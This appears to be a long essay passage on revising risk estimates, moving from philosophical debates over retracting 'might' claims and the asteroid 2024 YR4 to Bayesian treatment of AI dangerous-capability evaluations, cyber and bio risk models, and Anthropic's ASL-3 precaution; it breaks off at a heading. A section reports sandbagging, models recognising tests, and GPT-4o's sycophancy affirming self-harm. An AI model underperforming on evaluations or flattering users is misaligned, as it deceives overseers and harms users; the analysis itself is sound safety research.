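In the standard example, Sally says "Joe might be in Boston." George replies that Joe can't be, because he saw him in the hall five minutes ago, and Sally says "Oh, then I guess I was wrong." According to contextualists, Sally's first statement meant that nothing she knew ruled out Joe's being in Boston. That was true when she said it, and George's news doesn't change what she knew then, so it is hard to see what she was wrong about.

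The philosopher John MacFarlane takes such retractions as evidence for assessment relativism. As Khoo and Philips (2017) explain the difference, contextualists think that a "might" sentence expresses different propositions in different contexts, depending on whose evidence is relevant. Relativists think it expresses a single proposition, which can be true relative to one body of evidence and false relative to another. MacFarlane adds two rules:

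- You may assert something only if it is true as assessed from your situation when you assert it.
- You must retract an earlier assertion if it is not true as assessed from your situation now.

Sally was therefore entitled to say that Joe might be in Boston, even though she must now take it back.

The obligation to retract sets MacFarlane's view apart. On a milder view, the truth of "Joe might be in Boston" also varies with the evidence, but only the evidence at the time of speaking counts when judging Sally's assertion. Marques (2018) points out in *Retractions* that if retraction weren't obligatory, relativism and contextualism would require the same things of speakers.

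The rule would be very demanding if applied to risk. The householder would have to retract Monday's 30% on Thursday, and if a second test then came back positive, she would have to retract the 4.3% too. A weather forecaster who revised tomorrow's chance of rain every hour would have to retract the previous estimate each time.

One contextualist reply uses a case from Kai von Fintel and Anthony Gillies. Alex tells Billy that the keys might be in the drawer. Billy looks, doesn't find them and asks why Alex said that. Alex answers that he only said they *might* be there. He sounds a little irritable but doesn't seem to be breaking any rule. MacFarlane responds that speakers like Alex may have meant a claim whose truth depends only on the evidence at the time. Marques (2024), in *Falsity and Retraction*, doubts that ordinary speakers have intentions fine enough to choose between that kind of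 claim and one that can be judged by later evidence, since even theorists struggle to explain the difference.

Von Fintel and Gillies also suggest that "I was wrong" can be about whether Joe is in Boston, rather than the claim that he *might* be. MacFarlane objects that this doesn't work for similar sentences. If Sally says "It's rumoured that you're leaving California" and George says "No, that's false", it would be strange for her to reply that she was wrong, because she only reported a rumour. But someone who says "might" usually treats the possibility as worth taking seriously, which someone who passes on a rumour needn't do. That could explain why only the person who said "might" has something to take back.

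Janice Dowell argues that the relevant evidence can include more than the speaker has. If Sally's claim was about what she and George could easily find out, for example by looking down the hall, it was false from the start and she is right to say so. Dowell also describes a case that relativists have trouble explaining. Someone buys a lottery ticket and explains that she might win. The next day, after the ticket loses, it would be odd for her to say, "What I said yesterday was false."

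Marques replies that people can have reasons to take back a statement other than its being false. If you tell a driver that there's a petrol station round the corner, and then realise he will assume it's open, you may want to withdraw the remark even though the station is there. A rule that speakers must retract what is false doesn't imply that whatever they retract is false. Sally may take back her "might" claim simply to stop people planning around the possibility that Joe is in Boston.

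### The experiments

If this reply is right, people will approve when a speaker retracts a "might" claim, without thinking that the claim was false. Knobe and Yalcin tested this on 159 people in the United States in *Epistemic modals and context* (2014). In their story, Sally considers all her information, concludes that she can't know for sure, and says "Joe might be in Boston." George then gets an email from Joe, who is in Berkeley. In another version, Sally says "Joe *is* in Boston." Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 (complete disagreement) to 7 (complete agreement), either the statement that what Sally said is false or the statement that it would be appropriate for her to take it back.

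MacFarlane's rule says that retraction is required, which is stronger than appropriate. Marques therefore repeated the experiment with 203 people in the United States, asking whether Sally was *required* to take back what she said. She then put all three questions to 334 Spanish speakers, with Barcelona and Valencia in place of the American cities and a different group answering each question. Kneer (2022), in *Contextualism Versus Relativism*, compared "appropriate" with "required" in the original story. The average ratings were:

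| Study | What Sally said | False | Appropriate to take back | Required to take back |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Knobe and Yalcin | "might be" | about 3 | about 5.5 | not asked |
| Marques, US | "might be" | 3.49 | not asked | 3.26 |
| Kneer | "might be" | not compared | 5.75 | 3.41 |
| Marques, Spain | "might be" | 2.17 | 4.43 | 2.91 |
| Knobe and Yalcin | "is" | about 6 | above 6 | not asked |
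| Marques, Spain | "is" | 6.19 | 5.89 | 5.42 |

For "might", people tended to think it appropriate for Sally to take back what she said, though the Spanish speakers were lukewarm. They didn't think her claim was false or that she was required to take it back. In the Spanish study, the ratings for "false" and "required" did not differ significantly, but both were significantly lower than the rating for "appropriate". These results fit Marques's explanation well and count against MacFarlane's rule as he states it.

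Another of Knobe and Yalcin's experiments had a less clear result. An expert made a claim, learned more and then said "I was wrong." When asked whether the expert was right to say this, participants gave an average rating of about 4, the midpoint of the scale, if the original claim had used "might", and between 6 and 7 if it hadn't. Contextualists still have to explain why the rating for "might" wasn't lower.

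The word "required" may also lower the ratings for any claim. In *Predicates of personal taste*, Kneer (2021) ran three experiments with over 740 participants on claims such as "fish sticks are tasty". When a man had liked fish sticks as a child but no longer did, participants disagreed that his childhood claim was false (2.24) and that he was required to take it back (2.77). In a comparison case, the man had said that fish sticks were tasty but had never liked them. Participants rated "false" at 5.96 but "required to take it back" at only 4.25. People seem reluctant to say that someone must take back a casual remark, even a false one.

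The Spanish results show that this reluctance isn't the whole explanation, because participants did tend to agree that Sally had to take back the false claim that Joe *is* in Boston. However, some may have wanted her to retract it because it was reckless, since she had just concluded that she couldn't know where Joe was.

Justin Khoo found in 2015 that people were willing to reject a "might" claim without judging it false. This supports the contextualist explanation of why the gambler who saw the coin land heads says "no" to the one who didn't. *Epistemic Modal Disagreement* (2015) reports two studies of when people think speakers genuinely disagree, and the results didn't match relativist predictions either. But Khoo and Phillips present further data that they think challenge existing versions of both contextualism and relativism.

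### The relativist answer

In 2018, the relativists Beddor and Egan responded with a more flexible theory, in which people can assess a "might" claim using either their own evidence or the speaker's, depending on the question they are trying to answer. People asking where Joe is should use the best evidence available, while people asking whether Sally did a good job with what she had should use hers. In an experiment, 85% of participants called a "might" claim false when the question was about the claim itself, compared with 67% when it was about whether the speaker had inquired properly. Beddor and Egan predicted this difference, but even the lower figure is uncomfortable for contextualists. Marques replies that such questions test how people reinterpret a sentence in a new situation, and don't show that people think the original assertion was incorrect.

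Dan Zeman defends relativism in *Relativism and Retraction*. He gives up the claim that speakers must always retract, and argues that the experiments didn't rule out that participants were adopting the speaker's earlier perspective. Someone who assesses Sally's claim by what she knew at the time would see no need for her to take it back. Zeman therefore adds a condition to MacFarlane's rule, so that a speaker must retract only if the claim is false as assessed now *and* the perspective used to assess it has changed.

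The theory needs an account of when people switch perspective, since otherwise it could fit any result. Zeman suggests that the switch depends on how important the speaker's original situation is to the present conversation. In the lottery case, the question is why someone bought a ticket. Explaining an action usually means looking at what the person knew at the time, so it makes sense to judge "I might win" by the evidence available before the draw.

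Marques thinks the amended rule still fails. Suppose a woman told her family last night that the keys might be in the car, and this morning everyone knows they weren't. Even if the family now assesses her remark from a different perspective, she doesn't seem obliged to take it back.

Zeman shows that the experiments haven't refuted every form of relativism. But his version is much less distinctive than the original, because it often allows the speaker to stand by what she said, as contextualism does. Contextualists can also adopt the idea that the question people are discussing determines which evidence counts. The remaining dispute is mostly about how best to describe the meaning of such sentences, and it makes little difference to what someone should say when she revises an estimate.

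### From "might" to "risk"

None of these experiments tests the word "risk". The results probably also apply to claims such as "there's a risk that Joe is in Boston", which is close in meaning to "Joe might be in Boston". It is less clear that they apply to numerical estimates, because ruling out a possibility makes it wrong to go on saying "might", while most new evidence about a risk only changes the number. Someone who says "30%" on Monday and "4%" on Thursday can easily say "it was 30% on what I knew on Monday", which makes clear which evidence she means.

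The direction of the change may matter too. In the Boston story, Sally raises a possibility that turns out not to be actual. People are often angrier about the reverse, when someone says that a risk is low and the harm then happens. Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou reported that direction matters for claims about taste. People who imagined calling a bubblegum "not tasty" and later coming to like it leaned towards judging their first remark false. When they imagined calling it "tasty" and later coming to dislike it, their ratings for "true" and "false" did not differ significantly. Kneer disputes this finding, and it concerns taste, so it is only a reason to test both directions for risk.

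The stories are also about private conversations in which little depends on where Joe is. Risk estimates often come from officials or experts, and other people act on them. An official who gave out a false figure has a much stronger obligation to retract it than Sally does, because families and businesses may still be relying on it. This is a reason to withdraw an outdated estimate, even if it correctly stated what the evidence supported at the time.

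### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024 and soon worked out that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. NASA's estimate of the probability passed 1% in late January 2025, peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, and fell below 0.01% within a week. Estimates from the European Space Agency (ESA) followed the same course, peaking at 2.8%.

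The estimates changed because astronomers were measuring the asteroid's orbit more precisely, not because anything turned it away from Earth in February 2025. Gravity determines almost all of its motion, so hardly anything about its path was a matter of chance.

A simplified example shows why a figure can rise before it falls. Suppose the asteroid's possible positions on the day form a strip 100 times as long as the Earth is wide, with every position equally probable. If the Earth lies somewhere along the strip, the probability of a collision is 1%. New observations then rule out two thirds of the strip. The Earth has a one in three chance of lying in the part that remains, and if it does, the probability of a collision rises to 3%. Otherwise it falls to zero. The average of the two results, weighted by their probabilities, is still 1%.

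The same reasoning applies at 3%. If further observations settled the matter completely, the estimate would have a 97% chance of falling to zero. So the rise did not indicate that the asteroid was getting more dangerous, and the collapse was the most likely next change.

If the 3% estimate was a claim about the actual chance of a collision, it was almost certainly wrong, because that chance was practically zero all along. The earlier 1% estimate was wrong too, though by less. On the modal account, if a slightly different orbit would have led to a collision, the risk was fairly high in February 2025 and is just as high now. The new observations didn't change how small a change in orbit would have led to a collision, so the modal account doesn't explain why people stopped worrying.

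Contextualism gives a more useful answer. The 3% was correct if it accurately stated the probability of a collision given the observations available on 18 February. NASA and ESA calculated their figures separately and got similar results, which makes an arithmetic error unlikely. Later observations narrowed down the orbit without showing that the earlier ones were false, so the estimate changed because of new evidence. The 3% is also correct on the semi-objective reading, because no mistaken assumption came to light.

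MacFarlane's original rule would require NASA to retract the 3.1% estimate, because it is false on the evidence NASA has now. NASA did not retract it. In its announcement on 24 February 2025, NASA spoke of having lowered the risk, but it also stood by the earlier claim, saying that the asteroid had had a small but notable chance of hitting Earth when it was first discovered. A flexible relativist could say that NASA was assessing the earlier claim from its earlier position, which is nearly the same as the contextualist's answer.

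The fact that the asteroid is going to miss does not by itself make the 3% estimate alarmist, because 3% already implies that a miss is far more probable than a hit. Showing that the estimate was too high would require finding a fault in the calculation, or showing that asteroids with estimates of 3% hit Earth much less often than three times in a hundred. Too few asteroids have reached that level for anyone to check this hit rate directly yet.

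### What a notice of revision should say

If a notice gives only the new figure, readers have to guess why the old one changed. They may wrongly assume that someone made a mistake, as many people do when a forecast changes, or they may miss a real mistake. A notice should therefore also give the old figure, its date and the evidence behind it, and identify which of the five reasons led to the change.

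Sometimes an estimate changes for more than one reason. Suppose that after her first negative test the householder confused the test's 10% miss rate with the risk, and told her brother-in-law that the risk was 10%. A second test also comes back negative, and she correctly calculates that the risk is now about 0.5%, again assuming that the tests err independently. If she tells him only that a new test lowered the risk from 10% to 0.5%, she hides her error and makes the second test look more informative than it was. She should tell him that the first figure should have been 4.3%, and that the new test lowered the risk from 4.3% to 0.5%.

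Her example suggests that, in general, we should work out what the old evidence supported when handled properly. If the result differs from the old figure, the difference is a correction, and the notice should state that the old figure was wrong. Any further change is an update. When an item of evidence turns out to be false, the notice should also name it, because other estimates may depend on it. For example, if the laboratory mixed up two samples, someone else also received the wrong letter.

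When an estimate changes only because of new evidence, the notice can state that the old figure was right for the evidence at the time but should no longer be used. If the new evidence was easy to get all along, the person who gave the old figure may still have to explain why she didn't look for it sooner. Finding asbestos after a 4.3% estimate is a good reason to recheck the survey and the test, but it doesn't by itself show that either was at fault. A few walls that test negative do contain asbestos, and their owners had the same evidence as everyone else with a negative result.

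## How far should a new evaluation move an estimate?

A result should move an estimate a long way only if it is much more probable on one hypothesis than on the other, as the householder's negative result was. Her method also works for an *evaluation*, a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, but it's harder to apply. A laboratory can check its test on thousands of walls whose contents it knows, while an AI developer has only a few similar systems to check an evaluation on and may also be unsure what those systems can do.

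Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new system has a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a company's network without human help. The procedure has five steps:

1. State the hypothesis and the evidence behind the current estimate.
2. Before the test, write down how probable each result is if the hypothesis is true and if it is false, and what the estimate will be after each result.
3. Run the test and work out the *likelihood ratio* of the result, which is how probable it is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false.
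4. Update the estimate using Bayes' rule.
5. Record what changed.

The hypothesis "the system could help terrorists" is too vague, because people could disagree about whether a given result had confirmed it. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, defines one ability by the result of an imagined randomised trial. A system has this ability if access to it would raise the share of science and engineering graduates who can complete a specified laboratory task by ten percentage points.

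For the network example, suppose one in five comparable systems has turned out to have the ability, so the developer starts at 20%. The evaluation fails to show the ability in 30% of systems that have it and in 95% of systems that lack it. In the remaining 5% of systems that lack it, the evaluation gives a false alarm, perhaps because the practice network contained an accidental shortcut. Out of 1,000 such systems, the counts are:

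| | Clean result | Ability shown | All systems |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Has the ability | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Lacks the ability | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| All systems | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

If the result is negative, the probability that the system has the ability is 0.06/0.82, or about 7.3%. If the result is positive, the probability is 0.14/0.18, or about 77.8%.

The likelihood ratio gives the same answers in a form that is easier to pass on. It is 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32, for a clean result and 0.70/0.05, or 14, for a positive one. A ratio of 1 would leave the estimate unchanged. Multiplying the odds before the test by the ratio gives the odds after it. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and 0.25 × 0.32 is about 0.08, which is 7.3% as a probability. A colleague who started at 50% could use the same ratio and would end up at 24%, so the two can agree about what the test showed even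 though their estimates still differ.

Writing the figures down in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. A developer who sees the system break into the practice network may then feel that the network was unrealistic. But the 5% false-alarm rate already allows for that, and anyone who wants to raise it afterwards has to explain why 5% seemed right before the test. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) hope to do something similar in public by registering predictions before *uplift studies*, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI help.

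The record should include the result, the likelihoods, the version of the system, the tools it had and the number of attempts. If someone later discovers a problem with the test, the developer can then recalculate the estimate, which isn't possible from a report that gives only "7.3%".

### Revisions that can be foreseen

Before the test, the developer sees an 82% chance that the estimate will fall to 7.3% and an 18% chance that it will rise to 77.8%. The weighted average is 20%, which equals the present estimate, as it did for the householder's wall. An estimate should therefore already include any revision that the person making it can foresee. If the developer thinks next month's evaluation will leave the estimate above 20% whatever the result, then 20% is too low today.

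As with asteroid 2024 YR4, the estimate here will probably fall. A fall of about 13 points is more than four times as probable as a rise of about 58. But there is no reason to lower the estimate in advance, because the rise is enough larger to offset its lower probability, so the expected change is zero.

The principle matters most when an error has a known direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that the worst behaviour found in an assessment is usually only a lower bound on the worst the system could do, so most evaluations tend to underestimate worst-case risks. If a developer accepts this but still reports the worst behaviour found as the best estimate of the worst possible, it is leaving out a foreseeable revision.

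The developer can still expect next year's systems to be more dangerous. Estimates of 20% for this system and 60% for its successor are consistent because they are about different systems.

### Weight of evidence

Two developers can both estimate 20% from very different amounts of evidence. Suppose the first knows of five comparable systems, one of which had the ability, and the second knows of 500, 100 of which had it. If one more comparable system turns out to have the ability, the share rises to 2 in 6, or 33%, for the first developer, but only to 101 in 501, or 20.2%, for the second.

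John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), called the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability its *weight*. New evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. The philosopher James Joyce, in *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005), argued that weight is reflected in how stable a probability is when more data arrive, and not necessarily in its size. A single figure doesn't show this weight, so a developer who reports 20% should also say how many systems the estimate is based on. AI developers are much closer to having five comparable systems than 500.

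However, an estimate with more weight can still move as far as one with less. A clean evaluation of the new system would take both developers from 20% to 7.3%, because Bayes' rule uses only the prior and the likelihoods. The 500 systems make it hard to change the developer's estimate of how common the ability is, but not to find out whether this particular system has it.

The likelihoods can be poorly supported too. If the evaluators tried their test on only ten systems known to have the ability, and the test missed three, the true miss rate could easily be 10% or 50%. The estimate after a clean result would then be 2.6% or 11.6% instead of 7.3%. Reporting that range would be more honest than reporting 7.3% alone.

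Keynes was unsure how much weight, the amount of evidence behind an estimate, should count in a decision. It clearly matters when someone can still gather more evidence. By Good's theorem, free evidence is worth having if it might change what one does. Estimates based on little evidence are usually the easiest to change.

### When a system does worse than it can

*Elicitation* is the effort evaluators make to draw out a system's full ability, for example by giving it better tools or more attempts. If they make too little effort, a clean result may be due more to the evaluation than to the system. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note that evaluators may test a system with less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than its later users will have. They add that small differences in wording and set-up can change results considerably.

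A system may also perform below its ability because it has learned to treat tests differently, which researchers call *sandbagging* when it is strategic. In 2025, Needham and colleagues reported that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily underperform on it, but evaluators can no longer count on models being unable to tell when they are being tested, which would prevent them from adjusting their performance.

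Evaluations of what systems tend to do can also miss problems. The Singapore Consensus mentions OpenAI's evaluations in April 2025, which reportedly failed to detect that GPT-4o had become *sycophantic*, or too ready to agree with users. The model then affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

Suppose the developer has a clean result and an estimate of 7.3%. An engineer then finds evidence that, if the system does have the ability, there was a one-in-two chance that it underperformed as though it lacked it. The 30% miss rate applies only if the system showed what it could do. Otherwise, a clean result was as probable as for a system without the ability, which is 95%. The probability of a clean result from a system with the ability is therefore:

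0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.625

The estimate becomes (0.20 × 0.625) / (0.20 × 0.625 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.125/0.885, or about 14.1%. It has nearly doubled without any new test. The table shows how it depends on the chance of underperformance:

| Chance that a system with the ability underperforms | Estimate after a clean result |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 7.3% |
| 10% | 8.8% |
| 25% | 10.9% |
| 50% | 14.1% |
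| 100% | 20.0% |

In the last row, the test is worthless, because the clean result was equally probable either way.

The 14.1% is an update if the evaluators had no reason to suspect that the system had underperformed, and a correction if they already knew that they had given it far fewer attempts than its users would get.

Better test questions can do little about this problem. Suppose the developer builds a perfect test, which never misses an ability that the system shows and never gives a false alarm. With a one-in-two chance of underperformance, a clean result still leaves the estimate at 0.10/0.90, or about 11.1%. To get below that, the developer has to make underperformance less probable. The developer could allow more attempts and see whether the scores keep rising, which would suggest that the evaluators haven't yet drawn out everything the system can do. It could also train a copy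 of the system to hide a harmless ability and see whether the evaluators can bring it out.

### Five clean results

If one clean result lowers the estimate from 20% to 7.3%, it is tempting to run more tests and multiply their likelihood ratios. This is correct if the tests are independent, given whether the system has the ability. But if one cause makes the system underperform in all of them, each extra test adds much less. The next table compares the two, keeping the one-in-two chance of underperformance in the right-hand column:

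| Clean results | Estimate if the tests are independent | Estimate if underperformance affects all of them |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 7.3% | 14.1% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 12.1% |
| 5 | 0.08% | 11.1% |

After five clean results, someone who assumes the tests are independent will put the probability that the system has the ability at less than one in a thousand, when it should be about one in nine. The later tests should barely change the estimate, because the first few have nearly ruled out that the system has the ability and is showing it. A system that has the ability but isn't showing it gives the same clean results as one that lacks it.

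Murray and colleagues expect the same thing to happen in their models of AI risk, which take evaluation results as inputs and assume they are accurate. Weak elicitation or sandbagging would make the models underestimate the risk all at once. The researchers say the probability of this would dominate every other parameter if the models included it.

Tests can also share less dramatic faults, such as using the same practice network or having questions written by the same company. Two tests that differ in method usually provide more evidence than two versions of the same test. For each additional test, it helps to ask what could have made the earlier ones miss the ability and whether the new one would miss it for the same reason.

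### No failures in 300 runs

Evaluators often want to know how frequently a system does something, not just whether it can. Suppose they run a system 300 times and it never takes a certain harmful action. The true rate could still be above zero. If it were 1%, the probability of 300 runs without the action would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Any rate above about 1% would have produced the action at least once with more than 95% probability, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound. When the action never occurs in a large number of runs, this bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs.

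Calculating the probability that the rate is below 1% requires a prior, so the bound alone does not show that this probability is 95%. It would be 95% if every rate from 0% to 100% had been equally probable beforehand, but few people would believe that about a system that had already gone through safety training.

Failure rates well below the bound can matter too. A system that fails once in a thousand runs would complete 300 runs without a failure about 74% of the time. If people used it a million times under the same conditions, it would fail about a thousand times.

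The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and that they resemble the conditions for which we want an estimate. Suppose the evaluators used ten prompts and ran each 30 times. If the system always responds to a given prompt the same way, they have ten observations instead of 300, and the upper bound is about 26%. If the prompts were ordinary requests, the 300 runs provide little evidence about how the system responds when a determined user keeps rephrasing a forbidden one.

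Testing alone can rarely establish very low rates. Murray and colleagues mention that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. By the same rule of thumb, showing this through testing would take about three billion flight hours, or more than 340,000 years, without such a failure. Engineers instead calculate the rate from what they know about the parts and how they could fail together. This gives them much lower figures than testing could, but the figures are only as reliable as the calculation.

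### The chance that the analysis is wrong

In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explain how to allow for this. Their main example was the argument that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would not cause a disaster. If X is the harm and A is the claim that the argument about its probability is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

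A safety analysis usually reports only P(X | A), the probability of harm if the analysis is sound. Suppose this is one in a million. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the analysis has a serious flaw, in its theory, its model or its arithmetic, and that the probability of harm would then be 1%. The overall probability is:

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000101

That is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw in the analysis. Refining the analysis until it gives one in a billion would barely change the estimate.

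The same correction hardly changes larger estimates. If there is a 5% chance that the developer's analysis of the clean result is worthless, and the estimate should in that case go back to 20%, the overall figure is 0.95 × 7.3% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 8%. The formula is therefore mainly a reason to distrust claims that something is extremely improbable.

The hardest figure to estimate is the probability of harm if the argument for safety is flawed. A flaw in the argument does not show that something is dangerous. If an engineer has miscalculated the strength of a bridge, the bridge will probably still stand, because most bridges do. If the probability of harm given a flaw were one in 10,000 instead of 1%, the overall probability in the example would be only about two in a million. A new technology may have no track record like that of bridges, so people can reasonably disagree about this figure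 by a factor of a hundred.

A separate argument for the same conclusion can greatly lower a risk estimate. If two analyses each have a 1% chance of a serious flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. If the probability of harm when neither analysis is sound is still 1%, the total probability of harm falls from about one in 10,000 to about two in a million. As with repeated evaluations, this works only if the analyses don't share an assumption that could be false.

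### From an ability to a harm

So far the hypothesis has been that a system has an ability. The probability that it does is not yet a risk estimate in the sense of a probability of harm. Ziosi and colleagues warn that evaluation results can't express risk on their own, and that there is little guidance on how to put them into a wider risk model. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) likewise calls capability scores inputs to a risk model, not its output.

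Because attacks vary in how much damage they do, the usual output is *expected harm*, or risk in the professional analysts' sense. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate it for each kind of attack as:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

The harm due to AI is the difference between this figure with AI and without it. For example, suppose a certain kind of cyberattack would change as follows if criminals could freely use a system with the ability:

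| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Probability of success | 2% | 4% |
| Harm per success | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $10 million | $30 million |

The ability would add $20 million of harm a year, or $5 million if safeguards prevent three quarters of it. But the developer isn't sure that the system has the ability. If the probability that it does is 7.3%, the expected added harm is about $370,000 a year, and if it is 14.1%, about $710,000. The engineer's discovery about elicitation therefore nearly doubles the expected harm, although the criminals, the safeguards and the system haven't changed.

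An attack often succeeds only if every one of several steps works. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps shows where a new ability would matter. If an attack has four steps, three of which succeed 80% of the time and one 5% of the time, the attack succeeds about 2.6% of the time. An AI system that made one of the easy steps certain would raise this to 3.2%, while one that raised the hard step from 5% to 50% would raise it to 25.6%. A high score on an evaluation may therefore give little reason to raise the risk estimate if the evaluation tests something attackers can already do.

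Safeguards and the way the developer releases the system are further factors in the calculation. Anterola and colleagues set the added harm from a system that the public can use through the developer's servers at 1. They give a lower number to restricted access, and allow a higher one if the developer publishes the system itself, because users can then copy it and remove its protections. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) leave safeguards out because they argue that determined attackers could currently get round them. Their estimates are for attackers with full access, so someone who thinks that a developer's safeguards work should lower these estimates.

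That report models nine kinds of cyberattack, from simple phishing to espionage by states. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would change each factor in one of the models, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues had a language model answer as five experts, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values. AI at the level of October 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine models.

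In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to *reduce* the harm. Part of the explanation offered is that unreliable tools could hinder skilled attackers. But the simulated experts' ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges, which lowers the average even if nothing else changes. So at least some of the reduction may come from the estimation method.

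Human and simulated experts could be compared on the small-business ransomware model, where they agreed fairly well about probabilities. They differed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers, for which the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. Because the model multiplies its inputs, the two groups' estimates of the total increase in risk differed by more than a factor of ten in places. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and present them so that experts can see where they disagree.

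Righetti applies the same approach to biological attacks in which one person or a very small group starts an epidemic. The model has six parameters, including how many people have the skills, how many of them would try, and how many people would die if an epidemic took off. If AI systems gave science graduates the laboratory ability described earlier and also helped with planning, the number of people capable of such an attack would rise about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual probability of an epidemic would rise only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that are less likely to try. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year if nobody took precautions.

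These are estimates of what would happen if AI had the abilities, so a developer still has to combine them with the probability that it does. If that probability is 14.1%, and AI makes no difference otherwise, the annual probability of an epidemic is 0.141 × 1.0% + 0.859 × 0.15%, or about 0.27%. It would be a mistake to report the risk as 1.0% when the system probably lacks the abilities, or as 0.15% because the evaluation didn't find them.

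Righetti's ranges are very wide. For the annual probability with AI, the 90% range is 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the report, and their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. Righetti values a life at about $8.75 million, so the 12,000 extra deaths a year come to about $100 billion. The reviewers' medians imply 6,000 extra deaths, or about $50 billion. If a regulator set a threshold of $75 billion, Righetti's estimate would be above it and the reviewers' would be below it, even though both rest on much the same evidence.

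Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence on biological attacks is too thin to support a numerical threshold. This doesn't conflict with Righetti's estimate, because a figure based on little evidence can be the best available guide to a decision someone has to make now and still be a poor basis for a lasting rule. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues do offer numbers, but describe them as their own illustrative starting assumptions. Even the harm from cybercrime without AI is very uncertain. They use an estimate of $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so a 1% increase could mean anything from $1 billion to $10 billion.

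The structure of the models also causes errors. Murray and colleagues don't model the link between the probability of success and the number of attackers, although more people would presumably try an attack that had become easier. They ask experts about average harm, and the answers are likely to understate the total if a few rare attacks do most of the damage. They also choose attacks that resemble past ones, so the results leave out entirely new kinds of attack.

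Numerical risk estimates have the advantage that events can contradict them. Touzet and colleagues want risk models to take in incidents as well as evaluations. An evaluation provides evidence mostly about the probability of success, while police reports and insurance claims provide more evidence about attempts and damage. If a model predicts that AI will increase the damage from some attack tenfold and the damage stays level, Murray and colleagues think the model needs a review. They admit that the comparison is difficult, because AI systems improve while the crime figures are still coming in, and nobody can be sure which systems a change in the figures reflects.

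## What do AI developers' risk findings claim, and how have they been revised?

AI developers rarely publish probabilities of harm like the ones in these risk models. They mostly report their findings in words, such as "cannot rule out", "meets the threshold" and "low". The findings appear in *system cards*, which developers publish when they release a model, and in longer risk reports. Some findings are about the AI system and others are about the developer's evidence, and it often takes a close reading to tell which.

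Many findings concern a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. Whether a system has reached the threshold is a fact about the system. Contextualists and objectivists can agree on this, because contextualism is a view about risk, not ability. If the system lacks the ability, "The system has reached the threshold" is false, however good the developer's reasons for saying it, but "We cannot rule out that the system has reached the threshold" can still be true, because it describes only what the evidence leaves open.

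### Anthropic's precaution with Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, which include filters that block help with biological weapons and security measures against theft of the model. Anthropic requires these protections for models that can significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) said that the company hadn't determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections, but couldn't rule it out.

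Most of the evidence compared Opus 4 with other models. It did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on proxy tests for weapons work, and some outside testers told Anthropic that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4 improved less, and Anthropic judged that it wasn't close to the threshold. Such comparisons show which model is nearer to the threshold, but not exactly where the threshold lies.

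Anthropic explained that its policy requires stronger protections if a model reaches a threshold or if the company hasn't yet determined that the model is far enough below it. The second condition depends on the company's evidence, so the company can follow it without knowing what the model can really do. A developer that skips its tests can't determine that a model is far enough below the threshold, so it has to apply the protections.

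Anthropic said it might remove the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 hadn't crossed the threshold. That would be an update rather than a retraction, because the company never said that the model had the dangerous ability. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how a model that has "reached ASL-3" differs from one that the company treats as if it had. Strictly speaking, ASL-3 is a standard of protection, so a company can apply it to a model that lacks the dangerous ability.

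### OpenAI's finding on GPT-5.3-Codex

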